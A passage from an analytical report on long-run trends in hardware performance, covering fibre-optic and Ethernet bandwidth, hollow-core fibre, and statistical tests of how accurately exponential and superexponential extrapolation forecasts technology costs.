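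Petal gains capacity by adding more paths for light. According to TechRadar's *Meta unfurls Petal, a 1,000,000 Gbps internet cable 4,300 miles long*, two-core fibre provides 48 channels from the same 24 fibre pairs as an earlier Meta cable. Each channel would carry about 21 terabits per second, slightly less than each fibre pair in Nuvem. Processor designers similarly added cores when clock speeds stalled.

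Demand does not seem to be growing fast enough to require a return to the old pace. *Connecting the AI Revolution* (Mauldin, 2026) forecasts that international bandwidth use will grow by 24% a year until 2035, doubling about every three years. Large technology companies and other content providers accounted for three quarters of this use in 2025.

### Ethernet speeds

Links between computers in the same building follow standards, so their speeds can only rise in steps. *Hardware has changed* (2025), a newsletter on computer hardware from Ignore Previous Directions, lists the speeds of Ethernet, the most common of these standards. Speeds rose tenfold at each step, from 100 megabits per second in 1995 to 1 gigabit in 1999, 10 gigabits in 2002 and 100 gigabits in 2010. After that they mostly doubled, to 200 and 400 gigabits in 2017 and 800 gigabits in 2024, often because engineers ran more connections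 side by side.

None of the tenfold steps was a discontinuity. Ethernet speed doubled every 1.5 years on average from 1995 to 2010, so a tenfold step equals about five years of progress, even before subtracting the years between standards. The later, smaller steps look smoother, but progress was much slower. Speed rose eightfold between 2010 and 2024, which is a doubling every 4.7 years. The size of the steps reflects how committees choose standards more than it reflects the underlying technology.

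### The delay of a short message

Bandwidth is how much information a link carries in a given time. For a single short message, delay matters more, and the telegraph's reductions in delay included two of the largest discontinuities AI Impacts found in any trend.

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* tracks the fastest average speed at which a 140-character message could cross the Atlantic. Until 1858, messages went by ship and took over a week. The first telegraph cable, laid that year, produced a discontinuity equal to 2,085 years of progress at past rates, and a better cable in 1866 produced another of 1,335 years.

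But the first cable carried very little. Queen Victoria's 98-word message took 16 hours, or about six words an hour, because the signals were so weak that operators had to confirm and repeat them, according to Conversable Economist's *When information flows became fast* (2018). President Buchanan's 149-word reply took 10 hours, or about 15 words an hour. After about 400 messages, an engineer raised the voltage to strengthen the signal and destroyed the cable's insulation.

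The 1858 cable delivered short messages much sooner than a ship could, but it did not set a record for bandwidth. At the speed of the Queen's message, it would have sent 140 characters in about four hours, compared with a week by sea. Grace notes that a ship was still faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words. Ships also carried many letters at once. A steamer that delivered 10,000 letters of 300 words each in ten days would have moved 12,500 words an hour, about 2,000 times as many as the cable.

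Delay also has a limit that bandwidth lacks, because no signal can travel faster than light in a vacuum. Light in ordinary fibre travels at about two thirds of that speed and takes 32 milliseconds to cover the 6,552 km of EXA Meridian. The minimum delay for any cable on that route is about 22 milliseconds.

### How much one fibre can carry

In 1948 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, showed that the capacity of a channel is at most

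*C* = *W* × log₂(1 + SNR),

where *W* is the width of the spectrum it uses, in hertz, and SNR the ratio of signal power to noise power. Doubling the spectrum doubles capacity, but doubling the power of a strong signal adds only about one bit per second per hertz.

In glass, extra power eventually makes things worse. Intense light changes how fast light travels through the glass, so strong signals distort one another. Saber and Jiang (2026), in *Beyond Silica Assumptions*, explain that this distortion acts like noise that grows with roughly the cube of the power *P*. If the amplifiers add a fixed noise *N*, then

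SNR = *P* / (*N* + *ηP*³),

where *η* measures how strongly the glass distorts. The ratio is highest when the distortion equals half the amplifier noise, and beyond that point more power reduces capacity. In typical systems the best power is only one or two milliwatts per channel.

Earlier estimates put the limit for one fibre at about 200 terabits per second, assuming 12.5 terahertz of usable spectrum and 16 bits per second per hertz. In 2025 NICT still gave a limit of about 250 terabits per second for standard fibre, although its researchers had reached 402 the year before by using a wider spectrum. NICT's *World Record* (2026) describes their newest record, 450 terabits per second through fibre already in the ground in London. The signal filled 42.4 terahertz, more than four times what commercial systems use, and carried 10.6 bits per second per hertz, well below the 16 assumed earlier.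 The researchers needed new amplifiers for the additional wavelengths, and they calculated the data rate assuming an ideal error-correcting code.

The 2026 record is only 12% above that of 2024. It also covers just 39 km, so its bandwidth-distance product is about a hundredth of the 2025 record. For the 2025 record, NICT packed 19 cores into a fibre of standard thickness, with each core carrying about 54 terabits per second. The cores are so close together that their signals mix, and a processor has to separate them at the far end. The bandwidth-distance product was only 9% higher than in NICT's previous record for fibres of that thickness, in which four cores together carried 138 terabits per second over 12,345 km.

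### Hollow-core fibre

If glass causes both the distortion and most of the loss, one solution is to send the light through air instead. Hollow-core fibre does this, using thin glass membranes around an air-filled core to reflect the light back in. Petrovich and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft, measured a loss of 0.091 dB per kilometre over 15 km. Physics World's *New hollow-core fibres break a 40-year limit on light transmission* (2025) described the result as ending a long period of little progress. The lowest loss in solid fibre had fallen only from 0.154 dB per kilometre in 1985 to 0.1396 in 2024.

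The drop in fibre loss to 0.091 dB per kilometre is a large discontinuity by AI Impacts' formula. Loss in solid glass had been falling by 0.25% a year, and the drop equals about 170 years of progress at that rate. An earlier hollow fibre from the same team was only 4 km long, and different methods put its loss anywhere between 0.055 and 0.11 dB per kilometre. Even the highest figure would have been about 95 years ahead of the trend. However, the trend was so flat that a 2.5% improvement would count as ten years of progress. The change looks abrupt because hollow-core fibre, which was improving quickly, overtook solid glass, which had almost stopped improving. Loss in hollow-core fibre itself fell without a jump of that kind, from 0.65 dB per kilometre in 2019 to 0.174 in 2022 and 0.091 in 2025, halving about every two years.

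Losses have since fallen further. *Energy-Efficient Hollow-Core Fibre Transmission* (2026) cites 0.052 dB/km over 40 km, and Franco, in *A hollow-core fiber cable just carried 51.3 Tb/s across 200 km*, reports 0.040 dB/km in the laboratory of the Chinese manufacturer YOFC. Saber and Jiang of Huawei warn that results from different measurement methods can differ by tens of per cent at such low losses. Fibre in production has a loss of 0.10 to 0.15 dB/km, according to *Hollow-Core Fiber in Direct-Detection Optical Networks* (2026).

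The sharp drop in loss has not yet produced a jump in bandwidth. Xinhua's *China completes 1,000-km hollow-core fiber transmission verification* (November 2026) reported a 1,007 km link carrying 64 terabits per second in each direction. The link's bandwidth-distance product, counting both directions, is about a fourteenth of NICT's 19-core record. Global Times' *China completes world’s 1st 1,000-km bidirectional transmission test with hollow-core fiber* claims a distance record for real-time transmission over hollow-core fibre, whereas NICT processed its signals afterwards. The technicians say the technology doubles capacity and extends distance by 60% compared with the best solid fibre. Even if both gains apply at once, the product improves 3.2-fold, equal to between four and five years of progress at the rate since 1999.

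The gain is modest because, by Shannon's formula, capacity grows only with the logarithm of the signal-to-noise ratio. Distortion in hollow-core fibre is low enough to allow perhaps a hundred times the power, but a hundredfold better signal-to-noise ratio adds only 6.6 bits per second per hertz in each polarization. Solid glass allows about 8 over 1,000 km, so capacity would rise by about 80%. Saber and Jiang list several things that could reduce the gain in practice, including noise in the transmitters and receivers, carbon dioxide and water vapour in the core that absorb particular wavelengths, and stray light that takes a slower path. Using a wider spectrum could add more capacity, since hollow-core fibre has low loss over a broader range, but suitable amplifiers do not yet exist for much of that range.

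The reduction in delay is more certain. Light crossed the Chinese link in 3.43 milliseconds, compared with about 4.9 milliseconds in solid glass. A commercial hollow-core line already connects Shenzhen and Hong Kong for financial trading.

Hollow-core fibre seems unlikely to play a dominant role in communication networks as a whole within five years, although researchers at University College London expect it to, as Warwick (2026) reports in *UK university lab hails ‘first major development in optical fibre technology’*. Winzer notes that operators take almost no fibre out of service, and at growth of 15% a year the installed length doubles in about five years. Even if every fibre laid from now on were hollow, about half the world's installed fibre would still be solid glass by then.

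## The shape of the curves and the accuracy of extrapolation

Forecasts of computing, storage and communication have failed more often because growth rates changed than because of sudden jumps. Disk density and clock speeds both ended up far below their old trends without any discontinuity. Anyone extrapolating these curves needs to know how growth rates have varied over the long run and how large the errors of simple forecasts usually are.

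### Testing the straight line

Koh and Magee's straight-line fits assume that the trend is straight on a logarithmic chart and that the points' departures from it are independent of one another, have constant spread and follow a normal distribution. Nagy and colleagues examined the departures and found that the first two assumptions failed, so they built a test that needs only constant spread and a normal distribution.

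Independence fails partly because of how technology develops. A computer that is well above the trend in one year makes it likely that the best computer two years later will be above it too, since engineers start from what already exists. If a test treats the two machines as separate pieces of evidence, it will be too confident. Nagy and colleagues therefore let the departures at two dates be correlated, with a covariance of

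*σ*² × e^(−*d*/*ρ*),

where *σ*² is the variance of a single departure, *d* the number of years between the dates and *ρ* the time over which the correlation fades. If *ρ* is ten years, the correlation is 0.37 after ten years and 0.05 after thirty.

To test whether the trend is straight, they needed a family of curves in which the exponential is one member. They used

*y* = (1 + *λ*(*α* + *βt*))^(1/*λ*),

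where *t* is time, *α* and *β* set the level and speed, and *λ* sets the shape. As *λ* approaches zero, the formula turns into the ordinary exponential e^(*α* + *βt*). A positive *λ* gives slower growth, with doubling times that lengthen. A negative *λ* gives superexponential growth, and the doubling time then falls by the same amount every year, namely 0.693 times the size of *λ*. With *λ* = −0.1, for example, each year takes about 25 days off the doubling time.

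Whether growth was exponential thus depends on whether *λ* is zero. The estimate of *λ* was negative for all six series, and every 95% confidence interval excluded zero. Storage, bandwidth and computing speed had all grown faster than exponentially, and so had the amount of each that a dollar bought.

If the doubling time falls by a fixed amount every year, it eventually reaches zero, and at that date the formula gives infinite performance. Nagy and colleagues calculated this date for each series, but the margins of error were too wide for the dates to be meaningful. They distinguished this mathematical singularity from the "technological singularity" of Kurzweil and others. Nothing physical can become infinite, so a series that follows such a curve must depart from it before the calculated date.

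### Steady acceleration or a single break

A series can also bend upwards because its growth rate changed once. Nagy and colleagues fitted a second kind of curve, two exponentials that meet at a break, and estimated the date of the break from the data. They also fitted a third kind, Kurzweil's double exponential, with a constant added to the logarithm. The constant keeps the curve from depending on the choice of unit, as AI Impacts' version does.

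A more flexible curve always fits at least as well, so they compared the curves with the Bayesian information criterion,

BIC = *k* × ln *n* − 2 × ln *L*,

where *k* is the number of quantities to estimate, *n* the number of data points and *L* the likelihood of the data under the fitted curve. A lower score is better. With 30 data points, each additional quantity adds 3.4 to the score and has to earn that back through a closer fit. The plain exponential has four such quantities, the power family and the double exponential five each, and the broken line six.

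The broken line scored better than the power family on five of the six series, all except the speed of a cable. The double exponential scored worse than the power family on four. But the differences were so small that Nagy and colleagues declined to rank the three curves. They could reject only the plain exponential, which did worse than the power family and, in a separate test, worse than the broken line on every series.

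An invented example shows how a century of data can rule out a single straight line but still not distinguish a smooth curve from one with a break. Suppose a measure follows the power family with *λ* = −0.1 and would become infinite in 2050. Its doubling time falls from 10.4 years in 1900 to 3.5 years in 2000, and over the century it grows about 59,000-fold. On a logarithmic chart, the best single straight line is off by a factor of up to 2.1, while two straight lines that meet in 1960 stay within 25% of the curve throughout. Nordhaus warned that estimates for early computers can differ by a factor of three, and no statistical method could detect a 25% discrepancy in such data.

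The two descriptions diverge quickly after the data end in 2000. By 2025, the smooth curve in this example is about 32 times as high as the broken line. A forecaster in 2000 would have had no good reason to prefer either.

Saying that history must have had breaks does not help either. Nagy and colleagues quote the investor Steve Jurvetson's warning that "one can tell any choice of stories from the selection of segments". They therefore used a computer to select the break and, unlike Nordhaus, still did not interpret the resulting dates as technological revolutions. They also expected the broken line to forecast badly, because anyone who accepts one unexplained change of rate has no grounds for ruling out another.

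One proposed theory of why technology accelerates supposes that an innovation needs many separate advances and arrives when the last of them is complete. With some further assumptions, the record then follows a curve in the power family. But *λ* can be negative, zero or positive depending on how the completion times are distributed, so the theory accounts for the family without determining which of its curves applies.

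### After the data ended

Koh and Magee published their data in 2006. If the trend was smoothly superexponential, doubling times should have kept shrinking after that. The table compares earlier and later doubling times for measures close to theirs.

| Measure | Earlier doubling time | Later doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Many-task processor performance per dollar | 1.2 years (2000–2005) | 6 to 7 years (2015–2022) |
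| Disk density | 2.1 years (2003–2011) | 8.5 years (2012–2025) |
| DRAM capacity per dollar | 1.5 years (1957–2020) | 4.2 years (since 2010) |
| Fibre bandwidth-distance product, laboratory | 1 year (1975–2000) | 2.7 years (1999–2025) |
| Capacity of a transatlantic cable | 1 year (1988–2001) | 3.5 years (2001–2026) |

All five doubling times lengthened. The match with Koh and Magee's measures is imperfect because they tracked functions instead of devices. Flash memory, for instance, has become denser much faster than disks. The best recent figure for computing is the 49% a year that Epoch AI found for AI chips in 2023–2025, a doubling every 1.7 years. Even that is slower than the doubling every 1.1 years that Nordhaus found for computing per dollar in 1995–2006.

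The superexponential curve therefore fitted the past well but failed as a forecast. The broken line does little better, since it extends the fast rate that followed its break. Koh and Magee's straight lines, which Nagy and colleagues had rejected, imply doubling times of 2.2 to 4 years. On this rough comparison, they are closer to the later rates than either of the curves that fitted better. This is probably luck, because a straight line does not predict a slowdown either, but it shows that a close fit to past data does not guarantee an accurate forecast. Nagy and colleagues themselves called fits of this kind unreliable guides to the future and asked whether the trends were sustainable.

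### Tuomi, Kurzweil and the word "exponential"

Ilkka Tuomi argued in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (2002) that speculation about the end of the law was beside the point because it "never was valid". He thought the law had lasted because people kept changing what was supposed to double every 18 months, from transistors in the 1980s to processor power and then to computing power at a fixed cost in the 1990s. With so many versions, somebody could always find data that supported one of them.

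Tuomi also examined the figures behind Moore's 1975 estimate of how much growth came from larger chips, finer lines and "cleverness". The newest chip on Moore's chart was a memory device with 16,384 bits. Moore plotted it at about 32,000 components but used 64,000 in the calculation, which Tuomi calls a "logical hat-trick". Intel did not introduce a 64-kilobit chip until 1979.

The criticism is fair, but it hardly affects the growth rate, because the error is spread over 16 years of exponential growth. Growth from one component in 1959 to 64,000 in 1975 is a doubling every 12 months. If the 1975 figure is 32,000, the doubling time is 13 months, and if it is 16,384, 14 months. The error matters more for Moore's explanation, because with 32,000 components the growth he credited to cleverness falls from a factor of 100 to a factor of 50.

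Another of Tuomi's observations has held up better. After Moore switched from the cheapest chips to complex ones, his line came to represent a maximum, and by 1979 he was calling it the "Moore's Law limit", the most complex chip that technology allowed. In a chart of chips that Intel made in 1977 and 1978, most were 10 to 1,000 times less complex than that limit. Like Koh and Magee's series, the law had come to describe records, so a buyer could not use the curve to estimate the complexity of an ordinary chip.

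Kurzweil's reply about cheaper computers missed this argument. The tests by Nagy and colleagues support Tuomi if "exponential" is taken in his strict sense, since none of the six series kept a constant doubling time over its full length. But the doubling times changed because growth had sped up, as Kurzweil had claimed and as Tuomi's readers would hardly have expected. The slowdowns of the past two decades are evidence against Kurzweil's view. Tuomi had warned in 2002 that Moore's law was becoming a misleading guide to the future, and clock speeds stopped rising two years later.

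### A random walk with drift

Someone planning a data centre can use a simple rule without knowing the true shape of a century-long curve, provided the rule's usual errors are known. Farmer and Lafond set out to measure those errors. They accepted that computing had grown superexponentially over long spans, but suggested that a constant rate might be a reasonable approximation over 50 years or less.

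The usual way to extend Moore's law is to fit a straight line to the logarithm of cost and read off later values. This treats each year's departure from the line as temporary. If a factory fire puts the price 30% above the line this year, the forecast for next year is still on the line.

Farmer and Lafond assume instead that

log cost this year = log cost last year + *μ* + *n*,

where *μ*, the drift, is the average yearly change and *n* is a random shock with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of *K*. Next year's cost starts from wherever this year's ended up. The effect of the fire therefore stays in the price, and further shocks add to it or offset it. Statisticians call this a random walk with drift. Disk prices behaved in roughly this way after the Thai floods of 2011, when they eventually fell again from the level they had reached, without returning to the old line.

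The forecast starts from the latest cost and continues at the average rate of the past *m* yearly changes. That average depends only on the first and last costs in the period, because the intermediate values cancel out.

The two terms of Farmer and Lafond's error formula follow from this. Independent shocks add their variances, so over a horizon of *τ* years they contribute *K*² × *τ*. The estimated drift contains the average of *m* past shocks, which has a variance of *K*²/*m*, and an error in the yearly rate repeats itself in every future year, so it contributes *K*² × *τ*²/*m*. The variance of the forecast error is the sum:

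*K*² × (*τ* + *τ*²/*m*).

The second part of the error, which comes from having the wrong rate, grows with the square of the forecast horizon. The two parts are equal when the horizon is as long as the past record, and beyond that the second part accounts for most of the error.

If *K* = 0.2, *m* = 10 and the horizon is ten years, the variance is 0.04 × (10 + 10) = 0.8, and its square root is 0.89. Since the costs are in natural logarithms, the typical error is a factor of e^0.89, or about 2.4. If the shocks are normally distributed, the true cost will lie between 1/2.4 and 2.4 times the forecast about two thirds of the time. Over twenty years the variance is 0.04 × (20 + 40) = 2.4, and the typical error is a factor of about 4.7.

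The table below uses Farmer and Lafond's values for three kinds of hardware. The last two columns express the error in years by dividing it by the technology's usual yearly progress.

| Technology | *K* | *m* | Forecast fall in cost over 10 years | Typical error, 10 years | Typical error, 20 years | In years of progress, 10 years ahead | In years of progress, 20 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
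| Transistors | 0.24 | 37 | 150-fold | 2.4-fold | 3.8-fold | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| Hard disks | 0.32 | 19 | 330-fold | 3.5-fold | 7.8-fold | 2.2 | 3.5 |
| DRAM | 0.38 | 36 | 90-fold | 3.9-fold | 8.3-fold | 3.0 | 4.7 |

The model forecasts a 22,000-fold fall in the cost of transistors over twenty years, with a typical range of about 5,800-fold to 84,000-fold. A buyer could be nearly certain that transistors would become vastly cheaper and still not know the price to within a factor of ten. The same error is small when measured in years. If the model is right, a twenty-year forecast of when transistors will reach a given price is typically off by less than three years. This helps to explain why people who forecast dates and engineers who have to buy a particular quantity of hardware can judge the same curve differently.

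### The test on 53 technologies

These figures are useful only if the errors in real forecasts are about as large as the formula predicts. Farmer and Lafond tested this by hindcasting, which means making forecasts from the data available at some past date and comparing them with what followed. They started with cost records for 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen significantly. Each forecast used only six years of data, or five yearly changes. That is far too few for a good forecast, but it let them make 6,391 forecasts with horizons of up to 20 years.

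To pool forecasts for technologies as different as milk and transistors, they divided each error by the technology's own estimated noise. Successive forecasts overlap and so share many of the same shocks, which means the standard tests don't apply. They therefore generated thousands of artificial datasets, with the same number of technologies and the same series lengths as the real data, and made the same forecasts on those.

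The errors grew with the horizon as the formula implies, but their squares were about twice as large as predicted. Farmer and Lafond traced the difference to autocorrelation, the tendency of an unexpectedly good year to follow another good one. Successive shocks in the same direction don't cancel out, so the cost ends up further from the forecast. Farmer and Lafond therefore let each year's shock include a fraction *θ* of the previous year's. With *θ* = 0.63, the predicted errors closely matched the real ones at nearly every horizon, and the distribution of errors fitted too. A test firmly rejected *θ* = 0, which would mean no autocorrelation.

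For long horizons and long records, this correction multiplies the variance by about

(1 + *θ*)² / (1 + *θ*²),

or 1.9 for *θ* = 0.63. In the example with *K* = 0.2, the ten-year error rises from a factor of 2.4 to one of 3.3, and the twenty-year error from 4.7 to 8.0. The ten-year errors in the table become 3.2 for transistors, 5.3 for disks and 6.2 for DRAM.

The correction is somewhat less well supported than the rest of the model. Farmer and Lafond chose *θ* = 0.63 because it reproduced the errors they had observed, so the overall size of those errors no longer tests the model independently, although their growth over 20 different horizons still does. The average of their separate estimates for each technology was only about 0.25. The estimates for transistors and DRAM were below 0.2, and the one for disks was negative. These series are too short to estimate *θ* precisely, so the correct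 figure for computing hardware may be anywhere between the uncorrected and corrected ones.

Farmer and Lafond's constant-rate forecasts improved as they used more past data, up to 16 yearly changes, the longest period they reported in detail. If growth rates had been drifting quickly, the older data would have made the forecasts worse. But at long horizons, progress was slightly slower than forecast. Up to 11 years ahead, this could have been chance. Beyond that, they found evidence that the forecasts were too optimistic, though from fewer technologies.

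Expert judgement is the usual alternative to extrapolation, and it can be less accurate. Farmer and Lafond note that for several decades, forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by about a factor of three. Experts may have an interest in the outcome or repeat one another, and their past accuracy is hard to measure. A mechanical rule at least has a known error, and Farmer and Lafond recommend using it alongside expert judgement.

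### Experience curves

Farmer and Lafond's rule depends only on time, but the passage of time does not itself lower costs. An older rule ties costs to production. In 1936 Theodore Wright reported that the cost of making an aeroplane fell by a constant percentage each time the total number built doubled. Forecasters call this relationship an experience curve, or Wright's law.

Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, gave the two rules the same test. They used 51 of the 53 technologies and wrote Wright's law as a random walk as well:

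change in log cost = *ω* × change in log cumulative production + shock.

For transistors they estimated *ω* at −0.85, which means each doubling of cumulative production lowered the cost by about 44%. The fall was 38% for DRAM and 47% for disks.

They also gave Wright's law a large advantage by assuming that the forecaster already knew how much the industry would produce, but it still forecast only slightly better than Moore's law. The two rules mostly erred in the same direction and by similar amounts. For transistors, accounting for production reduced the unexplained noise from 0.240 to 0.226. For DRAM it made almost no difference, and for disks it made the fit worse.

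Wright's law is hard to distinguish from Moore's law because cumulative production usually grows exponentially. If the logarithm of cumulative production rises by *r* a year, Wright's law gives a yearly change in log cost of *ω* × *r*, which is constant, as in Moore's law. For transistors, *r* was 0.58, so the product is −0.49, while the actual drift was −0.50. Yearly production can be erratic, but cumulative production is smoother. If an industry's output grows by 10% a year, its total to date equals roughly a decade's output at the current rate, so one year at half the normal output only reduces that year's growth in cumulative production from about 10% to 5%.

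One rule would forecast better than the other only if the trend in production changed sharply, and few of the 51 records include such a change. Stephan Alberth had earlier found experience curves vastly superior. Lafond and colleagues, using a different method and more technologies, found the two rules about equal, as Nagy, Farmer and others had in 2013.

The choice still matters a great deal to anyone who can influence production. If experience lowers costs, a government could make a technology cheaper sooner by buying more of it now, whereas under Moore's law it could only wait. Lafond and colleagues stress that nobody has established this causal link. The causation may run the other way, with lower prices attracting more buyers and so raising production. They also cite work by Magee and others on fields where costs fell exponentially even though experience, measured by patents, did not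 grow exponentially.

Cumulative production is also hard to measure because records seldom begin with the first unit made. Lafond and colleagues therefore had to estimate how much each industry had produced before its data started, using a method they describe as largely untested. For technologies whose production grew slowly, this correction is large and strongly affects *ω*. A forecaster who only wants next decade's price, and expects current trends to continue, can ignore production with little loss of accuracy.

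### Survivors and unpredicted breaks

The evidence that simple extrapolation works comes from an odd mix of 53 records, which Farmer and Lafond used because they were available. Of these, 39 are for chemicals and metals, many from a 1972 book by the Boston Consulting Group. Only transistors, DRAM, hard disks and laser diodes are computing or communication hardware, and no records cover processor speed or cable capacity. All but a few of the records give unit costs or prices, so the test doesn't measure how well the same rule would forecast performance.

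Longer records also carry more weight because they allow more forecasts. By Farmer and Lafond's formula, their 79-year record for American milk accounts for 1,270 of the 6,391 forecasts, while the four hardware records together account for 1,013. They checked whether this mattered by giving every technology equal weight and, separately, by discarding a random half of the technologies. Neither changed the results much.

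Selection is a more serious problem, and reweighting cannot fix it. A technology enters such a collection only if it lasted long enough for someone to compile its costs. Engineers abandoned Bell's hollow metal waveguides before they had a commercial price history, and an experimental memory that never reached the market leaves none either. Farmer and Lafond then dropped the 13 technologies without a significant fall in cost, including nuclear electricity, which became more expensive. They judged this on the full record, including years that were still in the future for most of the forecasts, whereas a real forecaster cannot know in advance which technologies to exclude. The measured errors therefore apply to technologies that kept improving and do not include the risk that a new one stalls.

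This objection has less force for someone forecasting the price of DRAM or disks, which were well established long ago. The danger there is a change in the rate of improvement. Farmer and Lafond acknowledge that several of their records contain such breaks. They did not model the breaks separately, but the errors they observed include the effects of breaks, which widens the published margins. They think breaks are not large or common enough to prevent useful forecasting. The margins therefore reflect the average effect of breaks across all the technologies, and they cannot be used to predict when a break will occur.

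Recent disk prices show how much this can leave out. A forecaster in 2008 who applied Farmer and Lafond's values for disks to IBM's average of 27 cents per gigabyte would have predicted a fall of about 19,000-fold by 2025. The price fell 18-fold, to 1.5 cents, which left it 12 years behind the forecast. The model's typical error over 17 years is a factor of 6, or about 12 after correcting for autocorrelation, so the miss was 3.8 typical errors without the correction and 2.8 with it. Adjusting for inflation would reduce both figures only a little. Errors that large should be very rare, even with the correction.

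DRAM is weaker evidence against the model. In the decade after 2010, capacity per dollar grew by about 18% a year, compared with the 57% implied by the earlier drift. After ten years the shortfall was about two typical errors, or one and a half with the correction. A miss that large is unlikely for any one technology but well within what one should expect among many.

These cases were picked because they slowed, so they are not a fair test of a statistical model. But processors, disks and DRAM all slowed within about a decade of one another. Farmer and Lafond treat the shocks to different technologies as independent when they estimate the chance that one will overtake another. If hardware technologies tend to slow together, a forecaster who extrapolates several of them cannot count on the errors cancelling out.

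The memory shortage of 2026 tests another assumption, that the shocks follow a normal distribution. Farmer and Lafond found little sign that extreme shocks were more common than a normal distribution predicts. But revenue and shipments imply that the average DRAM price in the third quarter of 2026 was about 4.5 times that of a year earlier. The expected change was a fall of about a third, so with a *K* of 0.38, the surprise was roughly five times the typical error for a single year, which should practically never happen under a normal distribution. Farmer and Lafond used yearly averages, which will spread the rise over two years and make it look milder, but still extreme.

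Future DRAM prices will show how permanent such shocks are. If prices follow a random walk, they will start falling again from their new level and stay far above the old trend permanently. If the shortage is temporary and production costs have not changed, prices should drop back towards the old trend when the new factories open, and a straight-line extrapolation of that trend will have been more accurate than the random-walk forecast.

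## Why the curves have been smooth

How far ahead a curve can be trusted depends on what kept it smooth and whether that will last. The smoothness has at least six plausible causes. Some would prevent large jumps and others would keep the growth rate steady, so a trend can jump and then resume its old growth rate, or change its growth rate without a jump.

### Many small improvements

Engineers improve many parts of a processor or disk at once, and the gains multiply. In 1975, Moore explained the growth in components per chip as the product of gains from larger chips, finer lines and cleverer device and circuit design. On a logarithmic scale, these gains add, and a sum of many independent terms fluctuates little relative to its size.

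Suppose *n* independent factors raise performance in a year, and the logarithm of each has mean *m* and standard deviation *s*. The logarithm of their product then has mean *n* × *m* and standard deviation √*n* × *s*. Relative to growth, the fluctuation is

(√*n* × *s*) / (*n* × *m*) = (*s*/*m*) / √*n*.

The blog post *Is Science Slowing Down?* suggests modeling progress as a thousand coin flips a year but doesn't work the model out. In the table, each project has a 50% chance of succeeding and adds nothing if it fails. The gains from successful projects are set so that performance doubles every two years on average.

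| Projects per year | Gain from each success | Successes in a typical year | Growth in a typical year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0 or 1 | 0% or 100% |
| 25 | 2.8% | 10 to 15 | 32% to 52% |
| 1,000 | 0.07% | 484 to 516 | 40% to 43% |

With 25 projects instead of one, the fluctuation is a fifth as large. Performance doubles in one year, which normally takes two, only if every project succeeds. The chance of that is one in two with one project and about one in 34 million with 25.

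Real hardware prices fluctuate much more than a thousand coin flips would. In the data of Farmer and Lafond, the yearly scatter in transistor prices is 48% of the average yearly fall, which in this model corresponds to about four projects a year. Disks correspond to about three and DRAM to fewer than two. Since these industries employ thousands of engineers, either their projects succeed and fail together or prices fluctuate for reasons unrelated to engineering. If every pair of projects has a correlation of *ρ*, the relative fluctuation in the coin-flip model becomes

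√((1 − *ρ*)/*n* + *ρ*),

which never falls below √*ρ*, however many projects there are. A correlation of 0.23 would be enough to produce the scatter in transistor prices. Shared equipment, a common physical limit or swings in demand could all cause it.

Scatter is also larger for technologies that improve faster. If fast technologies only had more projects, scatter would rise with the square root of the rate of improvement. If they had the same number of projects with larger gains, it would rise in proportion to the rate. Farmer and Lafond's power-law fit has an exponent of 0.72, with a standard error of 0.06, between the 0.5 and 1 that these explanations imply, which suggests that fast technologies have both more projects and larger gains.

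Multiplication stops smoothing progress when one factor is much larger than the rest, or when the weakest part determines performance. *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (2009) models a technology as a set of components that each interact with several others. The more interactions there are, the slower the technology improves. If some components have more interactions than others, a few can become bottlenecks.

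### Successive S-curves

Kurzweil argued that each technology follows an S-curve and that a new one takes over as the old one nears its limit. The trend in best performance stays smooth only if the new technology goes on sale while it is still inferior. It then takes the lead when the two perform equally well, so the trend changes slope without a jump. The first commercial fibre systems, for instance, were only slightly better than the best coaxial cable.

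Suppose each technology improves 1,000-fold along an S-curve, mostly within about 13 years, and a successor with a ceiling ten times higher follows every ten years. Record performance then grows by only 4% a year just before each switch and by 69% a year just after it. But on a logarithmic chart, it is never more than 1.9 times the value on a straight line through the switching points. If the chart covers ten powers of ten, that gap is less than 3% of its height, so record performance appears to follow a straight line even though its growth rate varies widely.

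If the successor is late, the record stalls. Disk makers shipped heat-assisted drives in volume only in 2025, long after growth in density had slowed. If developers instead keep a successor in the laboratory until it is mature, the record can jump, by about tenfold in the example.

Companies have good reason to look for successors. The number of people using a technology also tends to follow an S-curve. In the simplest model, the number of users *n* grows at a rate of

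*a* × *n* × (1 − *n*/*N*),

where *a* measures how quickly users win over others and *N* is the number of potential users. Growth is nearly exponential at first and stops when everyone has adopted the technology. Companies therefore try to move to the next technology as the old market fills up. Chip makers need growing sales in any case, because the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years. They also need computer systems that can use the faster chips, so slow progress in systems or sales can hold back the chips themselves.

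This explains why companies pay to develop successors, but demand doesn't guarantee that a better technology exists. People also draw the envelope in hindsight, when they already know which technologies succeeded. Guzey, Rischel and colleagues point out in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* (2021) that an economist a century or two ago would have studied gears, relays or vacuum tubes without knowing that transistors would replace them.

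Successive S-curves describe past progress in computing well, but they don't show whether or when the next curve will begin. Kurzweil expected a sixth approach to computing to take over by 2019, but chip makers still build processors from silicon transistors, and ordinary processors improve much more slowly than they did in 2000.

### Roadmaps and release schedules

Chip makers also planned their progress. A new generation of chips needs new lithography machines, materials and design software, which come from different companies and must be ready at about the same time. A supplier that finishes two years early has no customers, and one that finishes late may miss the generation. The semiconductor roadmap gave these companies common targets and dates.

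This coordination could prevent both delays and jumps. An engineer who found a way to make transistors four times smaller would still need equipment and design tools that could handle them. Fixed release dates also mean that many improvements are released together, in steps of similar size.

The industry met its targets, but that does not prove that the targets caused the progress. A good forecast would have matched the outcome even if nobody had acted on it. Computing had also been improving rapidly for two decades before Moore published his first forecast, according to Nordhaus's data.

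Chip makers' roadmaps may help explain why transistor counts grew so steadily. The number of transistors per chip doubled about every two years for more than four decades, while the growth rate of computing per dollar varied widely from decade to decade. Chip makers targeted transistor size directly, but computing per dollar also depended on computer design and prices.

A target cannot overcome a physical limit. The 2002 roadmap projected that clock speeds would keep rising, but heat stopped the rise two years later. Coordination would also fail if the companies could no longer afford the next step, or if an outsider with no stake in the schedule found a different approach.

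### Rising research effort

An industry can hold its growth rate steady by working harder. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, estimate that doubling the density of chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Their method starts from the equation

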